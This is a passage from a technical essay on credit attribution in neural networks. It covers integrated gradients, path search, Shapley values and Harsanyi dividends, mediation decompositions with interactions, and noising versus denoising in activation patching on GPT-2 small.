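The first equality holds because we count each path once, the second follows from the chain rule, and the third follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The first equality alone implies that the credit of any group equals the total credit of the subgroups we divide it into, which Liu and colleagues call hierarchical completeness.

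Grouping the paths by their starting point gives integrated gradients, and grouping them by the neuron they pass through in one layer gives conductance. In a residual network, we must also count the skip connection as a unit, because otherwise the paths that bypass the layer belong to no group. In the small network, the two paths through c total −1, and the two that bypass it total 2.

C(H) can differ from the effect of removing H. For example, the two paths from a have a total credit of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, yet setting a to zero leaves the output at 1. The credits of groups add up only because we defined them as sums.

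In practice, the method also requires derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line, and they may not if the line runs exactly along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the attribution for max(x₁, x₂) is undefined when the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Numerical error is another practical limit. In a vision transformer, Liu and colleagues found that for one class of images the sum of the shares differed from the output difference by 1.8 percent with 128 steps and by 0.2 percent with 512.

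### Searching for the strongest paths

Calculating the share of one path or group of paths takes one backward pass through the network per integration step. But we still need a way to choose which of the enormous number of paths to examine.

The search would be easy if we needed the gradient at only one point. A path's share would then be a single product, and taking logarithms would turn the problem into finding the longest routes through a graph without cycles, for which there are fast algorithms. With an integral, a share is a sum of many products, one for each step, and the best way to extend a path at one step may be a poor choice at another. Liu and colleagues therefore use a best-first search:

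1. Work backward from the output once. For each neuron i and each step t, find Rᵢ(t), the largest absolute product of derivatives on any route from i to the output. It equals the largest value of |∂j/∂i| · Rⱼ(t) over the neurons j in the next layer, with R = 1 at the output.
2. Build partial paths from the inputs. For each one, keep a list of values v(t), one for each step, where v(t) is the product of the derivatives so far, the change in the input and the weight of the step.
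3. If a partial path ends at neuron i, none of its completions can have an absolute share larger than Σ_t |v(t)| · Rᵢ(t). Put the partial path in a queue ordered by this bound.
4. Take the partial path with the largest bound, extend it to every neuron in the next layer, and put the extensions back in the queue. A finished path enters with its exact absolute share.
5. When a finished path reaches the front, report it. Repeat until k paths have come out.

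A path at the front of the queue is the strongest one left, because its exact share is at least as large as the bound on everything behind it. The search can still waste time on paths whose contributions at different steps have opposite signs, since the bound ignores signs.

The search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Simpler searches that keep only the strongest neurons or edges in each layer did much worse. In a three-layer network, a search over edges had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested to find all the strongest ones, and a search over neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many.

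The method is not guaranteed to be fast in the worst case, and it needs a lot of memory. The 12-layer run reached 80 GB, and Liu and colleagues estimate that one table of derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Treating whole heads as units would shorten the list of paths, but a head contains many neurons with different derivatives, which makes a tight bound harder to find. For now, researchers can calculate the share of any path they choose in a transformer, but finding the strongest paths neuron by neuron is feasible only in small networks.

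### A silent neuron

Path contributions can show effects that cancel inside a network. With a = 1 and b = 2 in the small network, a → d contributes 1 and a → c → d contributes −1. The total for a is zero, the same as if a had no effect on anything.

Liu and colleagues looked for a similar case in a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They wanted a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active but sometimes contributed little, and they chose one that met three criteria:

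- It was active on at least 30 percent of the validation images.
- Its average absolute contribution to the correct digit's logit was in the top quarter.
- Its activation and its contribution were only weakly correlated.

On images of a 3, this neuron was active but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. Either its signals faded in later layers or they cancelled. To find out which, the researchers calculated the shares of all 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from the neuron through the next two layers to that logit. The positive and negative totals were both large and almost exactly cancelled. They were similar in size to the totals for the logits of 8 and 9, where the same neuron had a strong net effect.

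Conductance alone could not have distinguished cancellation from fading. However, the selection criteria favoured neurons whose effects vary, so this neuron may not be typical. Across the whole first layer, Liu and colleagues found some neurons with strong paths that cancelled and others whose paths were all weak.

They also studied ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies photographs. They chose two blocks at a time and grouped the paths by which of each block's 12 heads, if any, a path used. This gives 1 group that bypasses the heads of both blocks, 24 groups that use one head, and 144 that use two. The two-head groups had a small net contribution, but in several cases this was because positive and negative parts of similar size mostly cancelled. The pattern among pairs of heads also varied, and sometimes changed sign, between photographs of the same kind of object. The researchers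 do not claim to know what these pairs of heads compute.

In a model of the mouse retina, the strongest inhibitory paths to one cell ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory paths. Three of the cell's 256 paths were enough to closely reproduce its response pattern.

### When the result equals the Shapley value

If we give every path its own copy of the input, as in path patching, a path's contribution is the integrated gradient for its copy as all the copies move together from the baseline to the input. To compute the Shapley value, we instead switch the copies one at a time and average each copy's effect on the output over every order. The two methods give the same contributions on the small network, but not in general.

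*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) extends a game's payoff to players who are only partly present, using a function that is linear in each player's degree of presence. Integrating this function's partial derivatives as all the players go from absent to present together gives the Shapley value. *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993) builds on this result. If a network's output is linear in each path's copy of the input, the network is Owen's function, and path contributions equal Shapley values. The small network meets this condition because a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂ is linear in each of its four variables.

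Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two rules agree exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of one variable each. They therefore agree on a² + ab but not on ab².

Take ab² at a = b = 1, with zero as the reference. The output is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. On the straight line, both inputs equal t, and the shares are

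- for a: ∫₀¹ b² dt = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3
- for b: ∫₀¹ 2ab dt = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3.

The straight line always divides credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this fairer than the Shapley value's equal split, which they call naive. For a¹⁰⁰b, the straight line assigns 100/101 of the credit to a, while the Shapley value assigns half to each input.

However, the two rules agree if the network computes ab² in two steps, first c = ab and then d = cb. There are now three paths, a → c → d, b → c → d and b → d, and the output is linear in each path's copy of its input. Both rules give every path 1/3. The Shapley value therefore gives b half the credit when b is one player and two thirds when its two paths are separate players. Accumulated gradients give b two thirds in both cases, because the total for an input depends only on the function, not on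 how the network computes it.

Ordinary neurons can also make the two rules disagree. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input if this is positive and zero otherwise, and let a = b = 1:

| Neuron | Rule | Share of a | Share of b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(2a − b, 0) | Shapley value | 3/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| max(2a − b, 0) | Accumulated gradients | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| max(a − 2b, 0) | Shapley value | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
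| max(a − 2b, 0) | Accumulated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first neuron, accumulated gradients show more cancellation than the Shapley value. In the second, b prevents a from having any effect, but the neuron is off along the whole line, so its gradient is zero and neither input gets credit. The MNIST network consists of neurons of this type, so the size of the opposing totals depends partly on the choice of rule. Path contribution can also miss the strongest form of inhibition, in which one signal keeps a neuron off along the whole line.

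Sundararajan and Najmi describe another difference between the Shapley value and integrated gradients, which concerns demand monotonicity. If a function never decreases as an input rises, we might expect the input's share never to decrease either. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) lists this property as one that the Shapley value has and integrated gradients lacks. For example, take the function min(a, b) with b = 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives a the full credit of 0.9 when a = 0.9, but no credit when a = 1.1, whereas the Shapley share of a rises from 0.45 to 0.5. A residual block can compute this function as b − max(b − a, 0), so the drop in credit could occur in a real network.

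However, integrated gradients satisfies proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's share is proportional to its value. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring either answer for min(a, b) seems somewhat subjective.

### Why a straight line?

The main objection to this method is that the input could move from its reference to its actual value in many other ways. (Papers on integrated gradients call the curve it follows a "path", but it is a path through the space of inputs, not through the network.) Every smooth curve gives shares that satisfy completeness. In the small network with a = b = 1, the choice determines how to divide the −1:

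| How the inputs move from 0 to 1 | a → c → d | b → c → d |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0 | −1 |
| a = t, b = t⁹ | −1/10 | −9/10 |
| a = b = t (straight line) | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| b first, then a | −1 | 0 |

Moving one input before the other divides the credit the same way as freezing a or b in the algebraic expansion. A curved path can give any division between these two.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with two claims, neither of which holds as stated. They claimed that methods that accumulate gradients along a curve from the baseline to the input are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity and two other axioms, and that the straight line is the only curve that always treats symmetric inputs equally.

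The first claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a network's output can fall as an input rises. They show that the claim fails without a further axiom, under which no input gets a negative share if the output never decreases on the way from the reference to the actual input. With this axiom, the possible methods are averages over curves on which no input reverses direction. The Shapley value is one of them, because it averages over the curves that change one input at a time.

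*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives a counterexample to the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have the same reference value and the same actual value, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and any curve in all others without violating the axiom. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a method that adapts its curve to the model to reduce noise, and proves that this method also preserves symmetry.

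Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later repaired the argument by adding an axiom that an input's units should not affect its attribution. A model that uses temperature should give it the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This axiom requires the curve to keep the same shape for all baseline and input values. Among methods that use a single curve along which no input reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that integrated gradients is unique under several other sets of axioms, but they doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

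These theorems are about attribution to inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend conductance as mathematically natural but offer no uniqueness result for it. One could apply the theorems to paths by treating each path's copy of the input as a separate input, but this requires accepting the axioms for a network in which the copies can differ.

A more practical argument for the straight line is that it keeps all the copies equal. The original network would reach every state along the line on some input, but it would never reach 12 of the 16 contexts behind the Shapley values in the small network. The inputs on the line can still be unnatural. A partly darkened photograph still looks like a photograph, but an embedding halfway between two words usually doesn't correspond to any word. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another curve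 that keeps completeness. Many other curves also keep it, so completeness alone doesn't determine which to use.

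## Reporting interactions instead of dividing them

Freezing, averaging and accumulating gradients all divide the −1 that the two paths through c produce together. Some researchers decline to divide it. They argue that when causes interact, the question of how much each one contributed has no answer, and that we should report the interaction itself.

### Bricks and mortar

This argument is much older than the work on neural networks. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man only mixes mortar for a partner who lays every brick, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick tells us nothing about how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin, a geneticist, was writing about genes and environment,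 and concluded that when causes interact, we cannot assign each an amount of a single outcome, such as a number of inches of a man's height.

The small network d = a + b − ab has both independent and interacting paths. The paths a → d and b → d are independent, since each adds its amount regardless of the other. The two paths through c, which carries the product term, interact because neither contributes anything without the other.

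Geneticists usually avoid the problem by using the analysis of variance to ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that this is a different question and that its answer depends on the population. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the function that computes d stays the same. If b is 1 on almost every input, d is almost always 1, and a accounts for very little of the variation in d. If b is almost always 0, d nearly always equals a, and a accounts for nearly all of the variation.

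Lewontin also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If a and b are independent, and a is 1 in 50 percent of cases and b is 1 in 90 percent, the variance of d is 0.0475. Fixing b at 0 raises it to 0.25.

He recommends studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of causes. For the small network, this table lists the outputs for the four combinations of a and b, and for its paths, it lists the outputs in all 16 contexts.

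In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. When gravity and an electric field both act on a particle, the forces add, so we can work out both. But the gravitational attraction between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses. We can work out how much the force would fall if we halved one mass, but not how much of the force comes from each.

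One reply is to ask only how much difference each worker makes, not how much each contributes. Removing either the mixer or the bricklayer would leave no wall, so each makes a difference of one whole wall. Both claims are true and useful, although the differences add up to two walls. Removing one path at a time from a network measures this kind of difference, and the resulting effects don't satisfy completeness either.

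Another reply is to use the Shapley value and credit each man with half a wall. This may be a fair way to pay them, and Shapley's original problem was how to divide earnings. Earnings have to go to someone, so a group needs some rule for dividing them, but the −1 in the small network does not have to be divided.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between statistical effects and measurable factors, such as particular genes or conditions in a field. Going from one to the other is difficult in biology but much easier in a network, where we can read every activation and know exactly how the output depends on it.

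### Three parts of a total effect

Causal statistics offers a precise way to report an interaction. As before, x is the actual input, x* is the reference input, Z is the mediator and Y is the output. The mediator can have its value from either run, and so can everything that bypasses it, which gives four possible outputs. We can define four quantities from them:

- pure indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
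- pure direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- natural indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*))
- interaction = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x)) + Y(x*, Z(x*))

The two pure effects are the direct and indirect effects that Pearl defined. The natural indirect effect also measures the mediator's effect, but with everything else at its actual value instead of its reference value. The interaction is the natural indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect.

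To derive the decomposition, add and subtract Y(x, Z(x*)) in the total effect:

total effect = [Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*))] + [Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))].

The first bracket is the natural indirect effect and the second is the pure direct effect. Replacing the natural indirect effect with the pure indirect effect plus the interaction gives

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction.

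In Pearl's example of the patient who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. If we want only two parts, we have to add the interaction to either the indirect or the direct effect, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

This decomposition comes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who later split the total effect into four parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* shows how the four-part version divides the pure direct effect into the effect with the mediator fixed at a level the researcher chooses, and a second interaction that arises if the mediator's reference value differs from that level. Patching always uses the mediator's value from the reference run, so this second interaction is zero and three parts are enough.

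The terms are easy to confuse because Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. Mechanistic Validity's *Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, a guide for interpretability researchers, gives the total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect that both start from the same run. This formula is correct only when the interaction is zero.

### The recanting witness

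In medicine, some of these effects are also impossible to measure. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out when this happens. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. In the paper's model, everything except the headaches affects survival directly.

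Suppose we want to know the effect of AZT on survival, excluding any effect through antibiotics. Pneumonia must then affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, but affect the use of antibiotics as if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. Formally, R is a recanting witness if the treatment reaches R along an included path, and R reaches the outcome along both an included path and an excluded one.

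If there is a recanting witness, no experiment can determine the effect in general. The proof uses two models that give identical results in every experiment. Here is a version with three equally common types of patient, showing who gets pneumonia:

| Patient type | Model 1, no AZT | Model 1, AZT | Model 2, no AZT | Model 2, AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no | yes |
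| C | no | yes | yes | yes |

In both models, one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. But AZT changes the outcome for every patient in model 1 and for only one in three in model 2. The effect we want depends on each patient's outcomes both with and without AZT, and a trial shows only one of the two.

Leaving out painkillers instead causes no problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can determine the effect if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. They also note that in linear models the effect can be measured even with a recanting witness. The theorem concerns whether experiments can determine the effect, which is exactly defined with or without a recanting witness.

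### A bypass around every component

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that every component in a residual network has a recanting witness, which is the stream that enters it. The stream also continues past the component along the skip connection, so isolating the effect through the component requires the stream to have its actual value where the component reads it and its reference value where it continues past. For an attention head, the path around it also includes the other heads in the same layer.

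They then work out what patching measures. Let h be the component's output and let r be what the bypass carries, so that later layers receive r + h. Denoising the component gives the pure indirect effect, because the bypass keeps its reference value. Noising it gives the natural indirect effect. Noising is more common, so most published scores for components include an interaction with the rest of the network. This interaction is zero if the later layers respond additively to r and h, and it tends to be small when the two inputs to the network are similar.

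Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that patching might not isolate a component's effect. However, the difficulty Avin and colleagues identified doesn't apply to a network, because we can run it on both inputs and obtain all four outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formulas depend on having these outputs.

One part of the objection still holds. A component has two well-defined effects, which differ by the interaction, and we have no better reason to call one of them its contribution than the other. The pure indirect effect measures the component's effect when the bypass carries the reference value, which is only one possible context, so "pure" doesn't mean that the effect belongs to the component alone. If we exchange the actual and reference inputs, the old natural indirect effect becomes the new pure indirect effect with its sign reversed. The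 interaction stays the same, which is a good reason to report it separately.

Some transformers have practically no interactions. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use its output to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs in 99 of them. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method could therefore do well on these programs without handling interactions correctly.

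### The interaction depends on where we cut

In the small network, let both inputs go from 0 to 1 and take c as the mediator. The bypass carries a + b, and d subtracts c.

| | c at its reference value (0) | c at its actual value (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass at its reference value (0) | 0 | −1 |
| Bypass at its actual value (2) | 2 | 1 |

The pure indirect effect is −1, the pure direct effect is 2, and the interaction is 1 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = 0. The decomposition is therefore 1 = −1 + 2 + 0. By this measure, the network has no interaction, even though it is our standard example of one.

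If we instead treat a and b as the two causes, each has an effect of 1 on its own and their interaction is −1, so the decomposition is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The two paths through c each have an effect of 0 on their own, and their interaction is −1.

These results are consistent because the first divides the network after the multiplication, where the contributions of c and the bypass add, while the others divide it before. A component can therefore have no interaction with its bypass even if its output comes entirely from an interaction between its inputs.

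This weakens the idea that reporting interactions avoids arbitrary choices. We no longer have to choose how to share the −1, but we still have to choose which parts of the network count as causes. A report that a component has no interaction needs to specify what the component was compared with.

### Interactions among several components

Researchers often patch many components together, for example when they test a circuit by removing everything outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend their decomposition to this case. Let Y(C) be the output when we run the network on the actual input but give every component in the set C its value from the reference run. Patching nothing gives Y(∅). They prove that

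Y(∅) − Y(C) = (the sum of the components' natural indirect effects) + (the sum of J(T) over every group T of two or more components in C),

where J(T) is the interaction of the group:

J(T) = −Σ_R (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

For two components A and B, the interaction is

J(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(∅).

The interaction between A and B is the drop in output when we patch both, minus the drops from patching each alone. For three components, the formula also subtracts the interactions of the three pairs, leaving only the effect that requires all three.

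The theorem holds because the outputs for intermediate sets cancel when we add up all the terms. The proof doesn't depend on how transformers work, so the same identity holds for any quantity that depends on which members of a set are present. The identity is exact for the same reason the decomposition with compensation terms was, and it also places no limit on the size of the interactions.

In the small network, patching a alone or b alone changes nothing, while patching both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the decomposition is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. When we started from the reference input, it was 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The same redundancy therefore appears as a positive interaction in noising and a negative one in denoising. To interpret the sign of an interaction, we need to know which procedure the paper used.

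Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the theorem to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by dividing the model's 144 heads into the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it. They patched heads with their values on sentences with unrelated names, and averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences:

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 4.75 |
| All other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

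The separate effects sum to 6.19, so the interaction is about −2.5. Patching the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also patched. This is the strongest argument for not dividing the interaction, because any single share for the other heads would hide that they help in one context and hurt in the other.

Ikram and VanderWeele make a similar argument about medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), pointing out that statisticians often regard such interactions as a nuisance even though they can contain important clinical information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol increased the risk of infection in younger people but reduced it in older people, so an average of the two effects would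 be misleading for both groups.

### Listing every interaction

If we want to refuse division altogether, we can report one number for every group of paths. The standard choice is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi. With v(S) as the output when only the paths in S carry the actual input, the dividend of a group S is

Δ(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

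A group's dividend is the part of its output that no smaller group within it accounts for. The empty group's dividend is the reference output, and the other dividends add up to the whole difference between the actual output and the reference output.

For the small network, the dividends are

- 1 for a → d alone
- 1 for b → d alone
- −1 for a → c → d and b → c → d together
- 0 for each of the other 12 groups.

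This list is a good description of the network, and it requires no decision about how to split the −1.

Dividends are also the coefficients of the simple games used to prove that the Shapley value is unique. We can therefore calculate Shapley values from dividends, but we can't recover the dividends from the Shapley values. If an attention head contributes one unit only when its query, key and value all come from the actual prompt, its only nonzero dividend is 1, for all three together. The query, key and value each get a Shapley value of 1/3, which is also what they would get if each contributed 1/3 independently.

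The main problem is the length of the list, since k paths form 2ᵏ − 1 groups. Even if we use the 144 heads of GPT-2 small instead of its paths, there are 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups in all. Calculating the dividend of a group of s heads also requires the output for each of its 2ˢ subsets.

The list might still be manageable if almost all the dividends were zero, but some simple functions have many nonzero dividends. Take the five identical voters who decide by majority:

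| Groups | Number of groups | Dividend of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Four voters | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| Five voters | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

Reporting interactions turns the rule "three votes win" among five voters into 16 numbers, some of them negative, even though no voter ever works against another. Each voter's Shapley value of 1/5 is easier to interpret, and stating the rule is better than reporting either.

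A compromise is to report only interactions between pairs. The Shapley interaction index does this by averaging a pair's interaction over contexts. It treats the pair as a single player, puts the players in a random order, and measures the pair's interaction when everyone ahead of it is present:

v(S and both) − v(S and the first) − v(S and the second) + v(S).

For the two paths through c, this is −1 in every context, so the index is −1. For the attention head, the query and key interact only when the value is present, so their index is 1/2. The other two pairs also get 1/2, so the three indices sum to 3/2, although the head contributes only 1. To get pair scores that sum to 1, we have to divide the three-way interaction among the pairs, for instance by giving each a third. The same problem arises whenever we report interactions only up to a certain size, because we then have to decide how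 to divide any larger ones.

### When we need one number for each component

A practical objection is that people often need a ranking. Someone with time to examine only 20 heads must choose which 20, and a list of interactions doesn't directly determine that choice.

However, a ranking requires only one number for each component, and those numbers don't have to sum to the output. To find the single head whose removal would do the most damage, we should rank the heads by the effect of removing each one. If we plan to remove several heads together, we need the effect of removing the set, which neither Shapley values nor the separate effects are certain to predict. A ranking therefore requires a number suited to its purpose, but it doesn't necessarily require dividing the interactions.

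Choosing which number to report can still be difficult. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by noising misses some backup heads, while ranking them by denoising misses heads that matter only when others are active. They suggest treating interactions as a warning that a ranking may be unreliable. A complete check would require examining combinations of components, which they acknowledge is infeasible in current models, so they propose first grouping heads with similar functions to reduce the search.

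People who want percentages have a better reason to divide interactions, because path effects measured from the reference condition don't generally sum to the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes this point about earlier work that reported each such effect as a proportion of their sum. In the small network, this method would give each direct path 50 percent and the paths through c nothing, but these would be percentages of 2 when the total effect is 1.

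The paper's alternative is to switch the paths to their actual values one after another and measure each change with the earlier paths already switched. The changes always sum to the total effect, but each interaction is credited to whichever of its paths is switched last. Averaging each path's change over every order would give its Shapley value.

Liu and colleagues defend division on other grounds. They regard a path's contribution as a summary of its effects across contexts, and hierarchical completeness lets them compare how much positive and negative contributions cancel among paths, edges and neurons. Leaving interactions undivided makes this comparison harder. If the −1 belongs to a pair of paths, one from a and one from b, we can't determine how much negative credit to set against the +1 on a → d. This is an advantage of dividing, although the amount of cancellation then depends partly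 on the division rule.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some theorems are narrower than the view they seem to support, that credit can't be divided. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that assign credit to input features and are both complete and linear. Linearity is essentially the Shapley value's additivity axiom, applied to models. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value. The paper proves that if the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

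A complete method can give an input the same share whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. For example, the one-input models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both go from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives x a share of 1 in both cases. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and reduces g to 0.77.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near a given input, detecting reliance on spurious features, and advising people on what to change to get a different decision. They recommend defining the task precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, which can work better than complex attribution methods. In the example, evaluating both functions at 1.1 answers the question.

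The theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail, but not that they fail on every model or question. They don't apply to methods without completeness, such as patching one path at a time. They also don't show that the shares are wrong as a division of the output difference, since the only possible share for both f and g is 1.

The theorems are about input features, so extending them to paths would require showing that networks with a separate input copy for each path form a rich enough class. But the same problem can arise for paths. Whether a residual block computes f or g, the path through it gets a share of 1. Reporting interactions instead of dividing them doesn't help, because there is no interaction and the path's dividend is also 1.

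*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about ranking strongly correlated features. Several models can fit the data about equally well but disagree about which of two such features matters more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then either change from model to model or leave the two features unranked. So no ranking can be faithful, stable across models and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features, not that shares sum to the output. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The theorem limits what we can conclude about features across models trained for the same task, but it doesn't prevent us from ranking or dividing credit among the paths of one fixed network.

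## How the reference input changes the ranking

Apart from the algebraic expansion, every method so far compares the actual input with a reference input. In the small network d = a + b − ab, the reference has been zero for both inputs. If we use 2 instead, the reference output is still 0, since 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so at a = b = 1 there is still one unit of credit to divide. But the Shapley value and accumulated gradients now divide it very differently:

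| Reference for a and b | a → d | a → c → d | b → c → d | b → d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | −1 | 1 |

All four signs reverse, and the paths through c now have the largest shares instead of the smallest. Both rows satisfy completeness, but they describe different changes, because the inputs rise to 1 from a reference of 0 and fall to 1 from a reference of 2.

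Some researchers see the scores' dependence on the reference input as part of the question. Others conclude that such scores do not describe the network at all. To choose between these views, we need to know how much the scores change with the reference input in real networks, and whether we can explain the changes.

### AND and OR

With patching, the direction matters as well as the reference. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two simple circuits to show that these tests are not symmetric. In both circuits, a component C reads from A and B, which are on for the actual input and off for the reference.

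| Circuit | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C switches off | C stays off |
| C = A OR B | C stays on | C switches on |

Noising finds A and B in the AND circuit but misses both in the OR circuit, while denoising does the opposite. In a transformer, two heads behave like an AND when the later one depends on the earlier one, and like an OR when they do the same job.

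When its inputs are 0 or 1, the small network computes a OR b, so removing either input alone changes nothing. But this depends on the reference. If both inputs are actually 0 and the reference is 1, noising either input changes the output and denoising either one does not, so the same network behaves like an AND. We therefore can't choose between noising and denoising by looking at the network alone.

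Denoising also tends to miss early components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". With random words as the reference, noising finds both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's activation already reflects everything before it.

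### How well the two rankings agree

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to later work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made that comparison on five sets of prompts. They patched every attention head in both directions, using exact patching instead of a gradient approximation, and averaged each head's effects over many pairs of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the lists order the heads identically and about 0 if they are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were:

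| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, reference with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | 0.513 |
| IOI, reference with unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for IOI with unrelated names and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for greater-than.

A correlation over all heads could make the problem look worse than it is, because many heads do almost nothing and their order hardly matters. But the most important heads move too. On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names, the two top tens have only four heads in common. Some heads change places dramatically:

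| Head | Role | Noising effect (rank of 144) | Denoising effect (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | copies the right name to the output | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) |
| 8.6 | steers the copying heads | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) |
| 5.5 | attends to the token after the repeated name's first occurrence | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) |
| 10.7 | works against the right answer | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) |

The roles of these heads explain much of the difference. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 belong to a chain that detects the repeated name and steers the copying heads away from it. As in the AND circuit, restoring one link of this chain has little effect in a run where no name repeats. Head 9.9 writes the name directly to the output, so restoring it alone has a large effect.

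The choice of reference prompt matters as much as the direction. When the names are swapped, the reference also contains a repeated name, so detecting a repetition no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Head 5.5 and the three other heads of its type then fall out of the top 26 under noising. The correlation of 0.919 between noising and denoising therefore comes from a comparison that hides part of the circuit, so their agreement alone does not make a reference better.

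### A bound on the disagreement

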